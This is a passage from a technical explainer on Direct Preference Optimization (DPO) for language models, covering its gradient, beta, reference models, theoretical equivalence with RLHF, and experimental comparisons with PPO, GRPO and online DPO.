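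Some labellers rank several responses instead of comparing two. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best response, then the best of those remaining, and so on. Rafailov and colleagues show that the term with $Z(x)$ cancels here too, so DPO has a version for rankings.

### What each update does

Write $u$ for the chosen response's lead in implicit reward, $\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x,y_l)$. The loss on one pair is $-\log \sigma(u)$, whose derivative with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference model is frozen, so only the policy's log-probabilities contribute to the gradient of $u$. The chain rule then gives

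$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat{r}_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient. The last bracket tends to raise the chosen response's probability and lower the rejected response's, but the two share parameters, so the chosen response can still become less likely overall. The factor in front of the bracket is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how wrongly the implicit reward ranks the pair. The weight is 0.95 if the rejected response's reward is higher by 3, and 0.5 if the two rewards are equal. If the chosen response's reward is higher by 3, the weight is only 0.05, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has little effect.

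Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model. Every implicit reward is then zero, so every pair has a loss of $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693, and a weight of 0.5. Suppose labellers compare our three answers many times and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. They choose B over A 73% of the time, and each of those labels pushes B up relative to A. The other 27% push the opposite way. If $p$ is the chance that labellers prefer the first answer in a pair and $u$ is that answer's lead in implicit reward, the average push in its favour is

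$$p\,\sigma(-u) - (1-p)\,\sigma(u) = p - \sigma(u).$$

This is just the gap between how often people prefer the first answer and how often the policy predicts that they will. At the best policy, the two are equal for all three pairs:

| Pair | Share preferring the first answer | Average push at the start | Average push at the best policy | Average loss at the start | Average loss at the best policy |
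|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 0.731 | 0.231 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.582 |
| A against C | 0.731 | 0.231 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.582 |
| B against C | 0.881 | 0.381 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.365 |

The expected gradient is therefore zero at exactly the policy that maximises the RLHF objective. The loss stays above zero because labellers sometimes choose the answer with the lower reward, and no policy can predict when. Each label still produces a nonzero gradient, so training settles only if the data contains opposite labels in the right proportions for their gradients to cancel. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) points out that most datasets have only one rater per pair or release only the majority's choice, so in practice any cancelling has to happen across similar pairs.

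Removing the weight can ruin the model, as happened when Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training. They printed two of the model's summaries of Reddit posts, both of which begin with a few relevant words and then repeat "when" until the end. They attributed the failure to the lack of any limit on how far the method lowers the probability of the rejected response, and they left the method out of their summary and dialogue comparisons.

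The reference model's log-probabilities are constants, so they disappear from the bracket in the gradient and affect training only through the weight. Without the weight, the gradient would not depend on the reference model, and training could keep lowering the rejected response's log-probability forever, since a logarithm has no lower bound. In DPO, the weight shrinks as the chosen response's lead grows, so pairs that the model has already learned no longer cause large changes.

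### Code, beta and the reference model

In PyTorch, a standard library for training neural networks, the loss takes a few lines:

```python
import torch.nn.functional as F

def dpo_loss(policy_chosen, policy_rejected, ref_chosen, ref_rejected, beta=0.1):
    # Each input holds one log-probability per pair, summed over response tokens
    chosen_reward = beta * (policy_chosen - ref_chosen)
    rejected_reward = beta * (policy_rejected - ref_rejected)
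    return -F.logsigmoid(chosen_reward - rejected_reward).mean()
```

Suppose training has raised the log-probability of a chosen response from −120 to −118 and lowered that of the rejected one from −95 to −96. With a beta of 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1. The difference of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.554 and a gradient weight of 0.43.

Rafailov and colleagues set beta to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for Reddit summaries, with little tuning. They trained on batches of 64 pairs and raised the learning rate to one millionth over the first 150 steps.

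Beta has the same role in DPO as in RLHF. In our example, the best policy at a beta of 10 gives the three answers probabilities of 0.494, 0.327 and 0.179, which is close to the reference. At a beta of 0.1, it answers B more than 99.9% of the time. In PPO, developers can adjust beta during training to keep the policy at a chosen distance from the reference. Lambert notes that DPO instead optimizes toward a fixed distance, which the dataset and beta determine in advance.

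A small beta allows large changes. Chen and colleagues rewrite the best policy as a statement about the ratio between two responses' probabilities:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $p$ is the share of people who prefer $y_w$. If 73% prefer it, the odds $p/(1-p)$ are about 2.7. At a beta of 1, the best policy multiplies the reference model's ratio by 2.7, and at 0.1 it multiplies it by about 22,000. That sounds extreme, but a factor of 22,000 is a change of 10 in log-probability. Spread evenly over the 300 tokens of a long response, it raises each token's probability by only about 3%.

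In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained each of two 7-billion-parameter SFT models with different values of beta, using about 64,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by GPT-4. They evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own, using a score that corrects for GPT-4's bias towards long answers. For the model based on Mistral-7B, they also measured how often the implicit reward and the policy's own probabilities each ranked held-out pairs correctly.

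| Beta | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral model | AlpacaEval 2, Tülu 2 model | Mistral pairs ranked correctly by implicit reward | Mistral pairs ranked correctly by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 50.0% (all ties) | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 74.4% | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 74.6% | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 75.1% | 60.5% |
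| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate text | 76.6% | 70.4% |

The best values of beta were well below the usual 0.1, but going that low is risky. The Mistral model did best at 0.01, while the Tülu 2 model was already worse at that value than before DPO. Accuracy on preference pairs is also a poor guide to how far to lower beta, since the Mistral model ranked the most pairs correctly at the beta that gave it its lowest score after DPO.

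Ideally, the reference model is the SFT model that wrote the responses in the preference pairs. Public datasets often come from some other model, which may not be available. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses with the SFT loss and using the result as the reference. They did this for Anthropic's dialogue data, starting from the base model Pythia-2.8B. This fine-tuning makes the dataset's responses more typical of the reference model, which reduces the mismatch between it and the model that wrote them but doesn't remove it.

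The loss also works with a reference model other than the one training starts from. When Liu and colleagues used stronger models as references, results improved only if the reference was similar to the model being trained, for example in architecture or pretraining data. Dropping the reference model from the implicit reward did no better than ordinary DPO with a well-chosen beta.

### Better than before, not necessarily most likely

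The implicit reward measures a change from the reference model, so a response can have a high implicit reward and still be unlikely. In the coding example, DPO ranks the pair correctly, yet the policy gives the rejected response a log-probability of −96 and the chosen one −118, so the rejected response is still billions of times more likely. The last two columns of the table above show the same thing in real models. At a beta of 0.1, the Mistral model ranked 71.8% of pairs correctly by implicit reward but only 49.5% by probability.

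Chen and colleagues found that most open models trained with DPO or RLHF gave the chosen response the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs. This is partly because chosen responses tend to be longer, and every extra token lowers a response's total probability. The reference models also ranked many pairs wrongly, and DPO rarely corrected those rankings.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO is equivalent to RLHF only under a hidden assumption, namely that the best policy for the RLHF objective gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This assumption may fail when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response.

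We can test this by changing the reference probabilities in our example to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. At a beta of 1, the best policy is then 0.854, 0.129 and 0.017, so it still strongly favours A over the better answer B. But B's implicit reward is still exactly 1 higher than A's, and the Bradley-Terry probability is still 0.73. The derivation's substitution therefore doesn't need the extra assumption, and RLHF has the same best policy. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF can also favour the worse response, as the best trade-off between reward and drift. Their example is better evidence of a limit of the objective that both methods share. Neither method guarantees that the better answer becomes the more likely one. With this reference model, B overtakes A only when beta is below about 0.35.

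### "Your language model is secretly a reward model"

The subtitle of the DPO paper refers to its Theorem 1. The theorem shows that DPO can represent any preferences that a separate reward model could, even though DPO can use only reward functions of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ and RLHF can use any reward function.

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so comparisons can't be used to distinguish them. They also have the same best policy, because adding the same amount to every response's reward for a prompt multiplies every exponential and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, which cancels. Training the policy therefore doesn't require choosing the right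 reward function from among equivalent ones.

Theorem 1 says that if beta is positive and the reference model gives every response a positive probability, then every group of equivalent rewards contains one that we can write as

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

for some policy $\pi$. The proof takes any reward in the group and subtracts $\beta \log Z(x)$. This amount depends only on the prompt, so the result is still in the group, and by the inversion above it has the required form with $\pi$ equal to the best policy.

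Each group also has only one such reward. If two such rewards differed by $f(x)$, one policy's probabilities would all be $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ times the other's. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so this factor must be 1 and $f(x)$ must be 0. For our three answers, the rewards 0, 1 and −1 and the rewards 100, 101 and 99 both reduce to −0.329, 0.671 and −1.329.

Training with DPO fits a reward model whose best policy we already have, because the network that defines the reward is that policy. This is why DPO has no second stage. A response's score is beta times the difference between its log-probability under the policy and under the reference model. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", leaves out the reference model, but a language model alone does not define this score. For example, an SFT model compared with itself gives every response a score of zero.

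The policy can be good at scoring answers without being good at producing them. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model with the DPO loss on pairs of routes through a network of points. The chosen route visited every point once and returned to the start, while the rejected one did not. The implicit reward was higher for the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, yet the model generated no correct routes. This can happen because doubling the probability of a correct answer raises its implicit reward by the same amount whether that probability starts at one in ten or one in a billion.

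They also compared implicit rewards with ordinary reward models on chat data, using the same six starting models, the same pairs and the same loss. The ordinary reward models ranked 75.2% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 64.6% for the implicit rewards. On mathematics and code, which neither had been trained on, the implicit rewards scored higher, at 72.0% against 62.1%. That result may not hold generally, because *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports a consistent disadvantage for implicit rewards. Theorem 1 is compatible with both findings, since it concerns which rewards a policy can express, not which ones a network will learn from limited data.

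### What the derivation assumes

The first assumption is that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Wills and colleagues give an exact test for this. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of a preference, $\log(p/(1-p))$, equal the difference between the two responses' rewards. For any three responses, the log-odds of the first beating the second, the second beating the third, and the third beating the first must therefore add up to zero. In our example, B beats A with log-odds of 1 and A beats C with log-odds of 1, so B must beat C with log-odds of 2, or 88% of the time.

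Suppose people prefer B to C only 80% of the time, which is log-odds of 1.39. Their preferences still follow the order B, A, C, but no set of rewards fits all three percentages. A larger network doesn't help, because the problem is in the preferences. RLHF's reward model makes the same assumption.

The second assumption is that the policy can represent the best distribution. Real networks can't represent every distribution, but a weaker condition is enough. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO finds the implicit reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. If the network can express the true reward, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, this match is exact and the policy is the RLHF optimum. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) similarly proves that the two methods give the same policy if the reward model and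 the policy can express the same set of rewards and the network can represent the resulting policies. If the network can't represent those policies, the guarantee no longer applies.

The derivation also needs data that cover the responses the best policy might give. Suppose labellers in our example compare only A and B. Their labels then determine the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, but not the probability of C. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.190, 0.310 and 0.500 has the same DPO loss as the best policy, even though it gives the worst answer half the time. Its RLHF objective is −0.47, compared with 0.329 for the best policy.

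*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves this in general. On the responses the data cover, minimising the DPO loss recovers the best policy only up to a constant factor, and the data don't determine where the remaining probability should go. For this reason, *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) assumes global coverage in its guarantee for DPO. No real dataset comes close to covering every possible response, so DPO's effect on the rest depends on how the network generalises from its training pairs. RLHF also has to generalise from limited comparisons, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, treats optimisation beyond the coverage of the preference data as the central risk for both methods.

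## Does DPO match PPO in experiments?

In 2023, DPO did as well as PPO or better on small models. In 2024, groups that took more care with PPO found that it usually beat ordinary DPO, slightly in general use and sometimes by a lot in programming. Since 2025, researchers have mostly compared DPO with GRPO, a PPO-like algorithm without a value network. In the most informative of these experiments, DPO did about as well as GRPO once it also trained on fresh responses from the current policy. The largest model any of these groups trained with both kinds of method had 34 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest assistants.

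### The original comparison, 2023

Rafailov and colleagues began with a task on which they could measure the true reward. A version of GPT-2 had to continue the openings of film reviews with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs and later scored the trained models, so its score was the true reward by definition. They made 22 training runs across several methods, varying how tightly each run held the policy to the reference model, and plotted reward against KL divergence from that model. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence.

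DPO even beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly instead of using a learned reward model, so reward-model errors can't explain the result. DPO earned more reward at the same KL divergence, which means PPO had not found the best policy for its own objective. This was true even for a version of this PPO with normalised rewards and tuned settings.

The second task was summarising Reddit posts, using the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57%. Each method used its best sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of GPT-J without fine-tuning, while DPO's fell much less.

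People then compared summaries from the two methods directly and chose DPO's 58% of the time. With 272 responses, the standard error is about 3 points, so the lead is real but modest. When GPT-4 made the same comparison, the winner depended on the prompt. GPT-4 chose DPO's summary 54% of the time when asked which was more concise as well as more informative, but only 47% when the prompt left out conciseness.

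The group also tested both models on news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time, and PPO's did so 26% of the time. This was early evidence that DPO can generalise without the extra unlabelled prompts that PPO uses.

These experiments showed that DPO works, but they were a weak test of whether it matches PPO. No model had more than 6 billion parameters, GPT-4 did most of the judging, and the dialogue experiment had no working PPO model.

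### Better-tuned PPO, 2024

Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with their improved version of PPO. They used Anthropic's dialogue data, with Llama 2 7B as the base model and GPT-4 as the judge. PPO's answer won 42% of the time, DPO's won 30%, and 28% were ties.

They also tried iterated DPO. In each round, the current model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model picks out better and worse ones, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The next round starts from the updated model. PPO's lead was smaller against iterated DPO, with PPO winning 36% of comparisons, iterated DPO winning 28%, and 36% ending in ties.

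Results on a safety dataset show how much DPO can depend on the model it starts from. When both methods started from a model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions, PPO gave safe answers 99.5% of the time and DPO only 55.4%. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised DPO's rate to 71.8%, and also removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%. Four rounds of iterated DPO reached 99.9%, but the answers were much less helpful than PPO's. They scored −2.96 for helpfulness, while PPO's scored 4.47 from the same starting model.

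The most one-sided result came from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. CodeLlama-34B wrote 1,000 programs for each problem, and ten of those that did best on the public tests were then run on the hidden tests. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the problems, the PPO model 22.4%, the iterated DPO model 3.2% and the ordinary DPO model none.

The model scored 15.2% before DPO training and zero after it, which suggests that the training run broke the model. Xu and colleagues report that it wrote many meaningless fragments of code. The two methods also used different training data: PPO used test results for programs the model had just written, while DPO used correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. So we can't attribute the 22-point gap to the loss alone.

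Iterated DPO's failure on APPS, the other programming benchmark, is harder to explain, because the model wrote five programs per problem and the tests labelled them almost perfectly. It solved only 34.2% of the introductory problems, compared with 38.6% for SFT and 44.4% for PPO. One possible reason is that the model often wrote no correct program, in which case the researchers used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response. Such pairs may teach the model to distinguish dataset solutions from its own programs as much as correct programs from incorrect ones. However, PPO did no better than SFT on APPS when the model was the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama.

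Ivison and colleagues controlled the data more closely. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 on five preference datasets, using the same pairs for DPO as for PPO's reward model, and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. The last four columns show PPO's score minus DPO's.

| Preference data | DPO average | PPO average | Reasoning | Coding | Safety | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
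| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.0 | +4.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | −1.0 | +0.5 | +12.1 | −2.7 |
| Anthropic dialogue | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +2.2 |
| Mean | 57.7 | 58.4 | +1.3 | +2.9 | +2.3 | −2.5 |

PPO had the higher average on every dataset, and its mean lead of 0.7 points was statistically significant. But within each category, the lead varied a lot between datasets. PPO's lead in safety came almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, the dataset that made both models less safe. On the other four datasets, the two methods were about equally safe. Coding was the only category in which PPO led on every dataset.

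The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of method, since DPO on UltraFeedback beat PPO on any of the other datasets.

PPO's results also depended on the reward model and the prompts. On UltraFeedback, a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised PPO's average from 62.2 to 62.8 and its score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, from 53% to 58%. With Llama 3 8B, DPO averaged 64.1 and PPO with the large reward model averaged 65.8. When the group mixed extra mathematics and coding prompts into that PPO run, its average fell to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3. A poor choice of prompts could easily outweigh PPO's small average advantage over DPO.

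### Loss, fresh responses and reward model

If PPO beats ordinary DPO, the reason could be its loss, the fresh responses it trains on, or its separate reward model. The experiments so far changed all three together. Variants of DPO let researchers change fewer of them at a time.

Online DPO is the extreme form of iterated DPO, in which the current policy generates new responses for every update. A reward model or an automatic check labels the responses, and the DPO loss trains the policy on the best and worst. Ordinary DPO, which uses a fixed set of pairs, is called offline.

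| Method | Loss | Who writes the responses | Separate reward model or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO on existing pairs | DPO | Any model or person, before training | No |
| Offline DPO on the model's own responses | DPO | The starting model, once | Yes |
| Iterated DPO | DPO | The latest policy, once per round | Yes |
| Online DPO | DPO | The current policy, at every update | Yes |
| PPO or GRPO | Policy gradient | The current policy, for every batch | Yes |

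Iterated and online DPO are more complicated than the original DPO. Developers again need a reward model or a way to check responses, and the policy has to generate text during training. But neither method needs PPO's value network or its token-by-token advantage estimates.

The table also shows why offline DPO on existing pairs is an imperfect baseline for a method that uses a reward model. *DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes another such method, treats DPO as a useful reference point but argues that the fairest comparison is with PPO using the same reward model, prompts and amount of generated text.

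### What fresh responses add

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same loss, IPO, for online and offline training. IPO is a relative of DPO with a squared loss that pulls the chosen response's lead over the rejected one towards a set target. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model labelled the pairs in four public datasets in place of human judges. In the offline runs, the researchers trained the policy directly on those pairs. In the online runs, they first fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs, then used it to compare fresh responses from the current policy. The policies had 770 million parameters.

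Online and offline training both led to over-optimisation, but online training generally did better at the same KL divergence, and its best policy beat the best offline policy on all four datasets. The gap was large for summarisation and helpfulness and smaller for Chatbot Arena and harmlessness. Poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the gap, because the researchers searched over several settings for the offline runs and used only one for the online runs.

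The online runs had both a preference model and fresh responses, so this result alone doesn't separate their effects. A follow-up experiment by Tang and colleagues comes closer. They saved every pair that an online run had produced, along with the preference model's labels, and trained a new policy on the same data in shuffled order. The new policy did little better than one trained offline in the ordinary way, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came much closer to the online result.

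So even good coverage and a preference model's labels were not enough on most of the datasets. The policy benefited from judgements on responses like those it was currently writing. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the responses can be slightly out of date. Training on an offline dataset built from the final online policies improved the SFT model only slightly, even though those policies had very high win rates. The experiments used small models and a simulated judge, but the shuffling result is hard to explain without some benefit from fresh samples.

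*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the same question on a more capable model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every method used the same source of reward. For mathematics, a program checked the final answer, and each preference pair combined a correct response with an incorrect one. For ordinary user requests, a reward model scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair. The researchers varied how often the model that wrote the responses received the policy's latest weights.

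GRPO used the same rewards with a policy-gradient loss. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage as its reward minus the group's average reward. In the table, GPT-4o judged both chat benchmarks, and dashes mark settings not run for that task.

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
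| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 100 updates | 58.9 | – | – |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 57.2 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new weights every 5 updates | – | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Of the experiments covered here, this one most cleanly separates the effect of the loss from the effect of fresh responses. Offline and online DPO used the same loss and the same source of reward, but online DPO trained on fresher responses. It scored 5 points higher in mathematics, 22 higher on AlpacaEval 2 and 12 higher on Arena-Hard. Changing the loss from online DPO to GRPO had no consistent effect. GRPO scored about the same in mathematics, lower on AlpacaEval 2 and higher on Arena-Hard.

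Training didn't have to be fully online. In mathematics, responses from a policy up to 100 updates old were as useful as new ones, which makes it practical to generate a large batch of responses in parallel while the weights stay fixed.

The mathematics results also weaken one reading of the CodeContests experiment, that the DPO loss cannot learn from right-or-wrong checks. It evidently can when the model often produces both right and wrong answers. But Lanchantin and colleagues tested a single 8-billion-parameter model and compared DPO with GRPO, not with PPO and its value network. They also chose which version of each chat model to evaluate by the training reward model's length-adjusted scores.

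### What a separate reward model adds

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, argue that earlier work gave too much credit to fresh responses. In their main experiment, they used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to label pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data and to evaluate the final policies. They trained an explicit preference model on those pairs, starting from the same 2.8-billion-parameter SFT model as the policy. Although the preference model had no extra data and no larger network, it estimated the gold model's preferences more accurately than the implicit reward of a DPO policy did.

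They then passed its judgements to the policy without generating any new text. In ordinary DPO, the weight on each update is $1 - \sigma(u)$, where $u$ is the chosen response's lead in implicit reward. Their method, DP3O, replaces the 1 with a softer target:

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{p} - \sigma(u).$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the explicit model's estimate of the chance that the chosen response is better, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the original label keeps. If $\hat{p}$ is 0.7 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the target is 0.85. Once the policy is more than 85% confident in the chosen response, training lowers that confidence, whereas ordinary DPO would keep raising it.

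Each win rate below is an average over two comparisons, one with the starting model's answers and one with the dataset's chosen responses. In the noisy versions, the researchers reversed some of the preferences at random.

| Method | Win rate, clean labels | Win rate, 30% reversed | Win rate, 45% reversed | Training time, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 | 1.55 |
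| Iterated DPO, three rounds | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 2.67 |

With clean labels, the explicit preference model closed half of the gap between offline and iterated DPO, which supports the claim that such a model matters. Fresh responses are the most likely explanation for the other half, which fits Tang and colleagues' shuffling test. The two studies disagree more about how much a preference model's labels help without fresh responses. Their datasets, losses and ways of using the labels differ, so neither result rules out the other.

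The noisy versions show a risk of relying on a reward model. With 45% of the labels reversed, iterated DPO got worse in every round and ended far below offline DPO. The preference model had learned little from these labels, but iterated DPO treated the model's choices as certain in each round. DP3O kept the model's uncertainty and did better.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai also trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback. DP3O beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2, by 17.6% to 15.1% for Mistral-7B and 19.3% to 18.2% for Llama 3 8B. They took the other methods' scores from an earlier paper, so this comparison is less controlled.

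### Results that favour offline DPO

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) found that offline DPO did slightly better than online DPO. They trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual assistant, on its own responses. The model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. They used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a response scoring about two standard deviations below the average as the rejected one. On seven Danish benchmarks, offline DPO on these pairs gained about 0.6 points over the starting model, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of it.

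Zhang, Basirat and Elliott suggest that online training amplifies the reward model's biases, because the policy keeps adapting to that model's scores. They did not test this explanation directly, and they call the result itself suggestive. To save compute, they also sampled only 16 responses per prompt in the online version. Their benchmarks cover skills such as reading comprehension and general knowledge, which preference training usually changes little, so there was less to gain than in Lanchantin and colleagues' chat tests.

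The responses used for this DPO training came from the starting model itself. When they instead trained EuroLLM-9B on responses from a different model with 3 billion parameters, performance often stayed flat or fell slightly. They attribute this to the source of the responses, though the other model was also smaller and may have written worse ones. Training on the starting model's own responses, labelled by a good reward model, may capture part of the benefit of online training when the model doesn't need to change much.

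Li (2026) ran a larger controlled comparison in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, with about 240 runs of Qwen 2.5 models in a single code base. The results were mixed. On GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 58.0% with a version of GRPO, 54.4% with SFT and 49.1% with DPO. The 0.5-billion-parameter model did slightly better with DPO (34.0%) than with GRPO (32.5%). On MATH, a harder test that the 1.5-billion-parameter models had not been trained for, five methods scored within 0.54 points of one another.

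The GSM8K gap may partly reflect the format of the answers. At 3 billion parameters, the starting model scored 10.7% when the grading program required an exact format and 62.9% with more lenient grading. Li ran no online methods at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so it's unclear whether the lead at 1.5 billion would hold in larger models. Online training also doesn't guarantee a better result. At 1.5 billion, two other versions of GRPO did much worse than DPO, scoring 39.6% and 5.2% after one pass through the data.

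Li also compared DPO with 19 variants of its loss in models with 1.5 billion parameters, training each five times. None was significantly better than the original. Online DPO and GRPO also had similar scores. These results suggest that the exact form of the loss often matters less than the data, although some of the variants and GRPO versions did very badly.

Offline training is most attractive where generating new samples is slow and expensive. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent, a model that searches the web over many steps before it answers. In their trial of GRPO, 50 updates cost about $350 in search fees, and each update took 20 to 30 minutes. They instead used SFT on 33,000 recorded searches, then DPO on 21,000 preference pairs. The agent scored 26.6 on BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese web-search benchmark, compared with 25.5 for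 WebSailor-32B, a larger agent trained with online reinforcement learning.

This shows that offline training can produce a competitive agent, but not that DPO performs as well as reinforcement learning, because the two agents were trained on different data. OffSeeker had already reached 24.2 with SFT alone, and WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with reinforcement learning, scored 31.8.

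A smaller experiment, in *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), changed only the training method for a language model that writes plans for another system to carry out. The system succeeded on 21% of its tasks with DPO and 18% with GRPO. The suggested reason is that rewards varied widely in size between instructions, whereas the planner only needed to rank plans for the same instruction. A 3-point lead in one setting is weak evidence, but the task does suit a loss that compares two responses to the same prompt.

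## If the two methods share an objective, why do their results differ?

As *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves, RLHF and DPO reach the same policy if their networks can express the same rewards and training finds the best solution at every stage. RLHF's first stage then fits a reward of the form $\beta \log(\hat\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\hat\pi$ is some policy that the network can represent. The RLHF objective for this reward simplifies to

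$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi),$$

which is highest when $\pi$ equals $\hat\pi$. Reinforcement learning then only recovers the policy that DPO would have found in one step.

The proof holds for any set of comparisons, however small or badly labelled. If the labels are wrong, both methods learn the same wrong policy. So when their results differ, either the two networks can't represent the same rewards, or training doesn't find the best solution.

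### When one of the networks is too limited

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They assumed unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, so only limits on what the networks can represent could cause a difference. They judged each final policy by the RLHF objective under the true reward.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't express it |
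|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best distribution | Tie | DPO at least as good |
| Policy can't represent it | RLHF at least as good | Either can win; tie if both have the same limits |

A one-parameter version of their example shows why the winner changes. Suppose answers A and B are equally good, with a reward of 1, and C has a reward of 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, and beta is 0.1. The policy gives A, B and C probabilities in the proportions

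$$e^{\theta} : e^{-\theta} : 1.$$

Any change that favours A over C also favours C over B by the same factor. The ideal policy favours A and B equally, so this policy can't match it.

With an accurate reward model, RLHF can still find a good compromise. Setting $\theta$ to 3 gives A a 95% chance and C a 5% chance, and raises the objective from 0.67 to 0.86. DPO stays at the reference because comparisons of A with C push $\theta$ up as hard as comparisons of B with C push it down, and comparisons of A with B are evenly split. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO, which trains on fresh responses, also stays at the reference in this example, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its gradient resemble that of the RLHF objective.

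The policy can now represent any distribution, but the reward model must always score C halfway between A and B. The best fit to the labels gives all three answers the same score, so RLHF keeps the policy at the reference and its objective stays at 0.67. DPO doesn't use the reward model, so it reaches 0.96, the highest possible value.

If both networks have this restriction, the methods tie at 0.67. If their limits differ, either method can win, sometimes by luck. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the reward model can express only one reward function, which wrongly ranks C above B. RLHF still beats DPO, 0.73 to 0.67, because that function ranks A highest, and moving probability to A leaves less for C. A reward model's errors therefore matter only through their effect on the policy.

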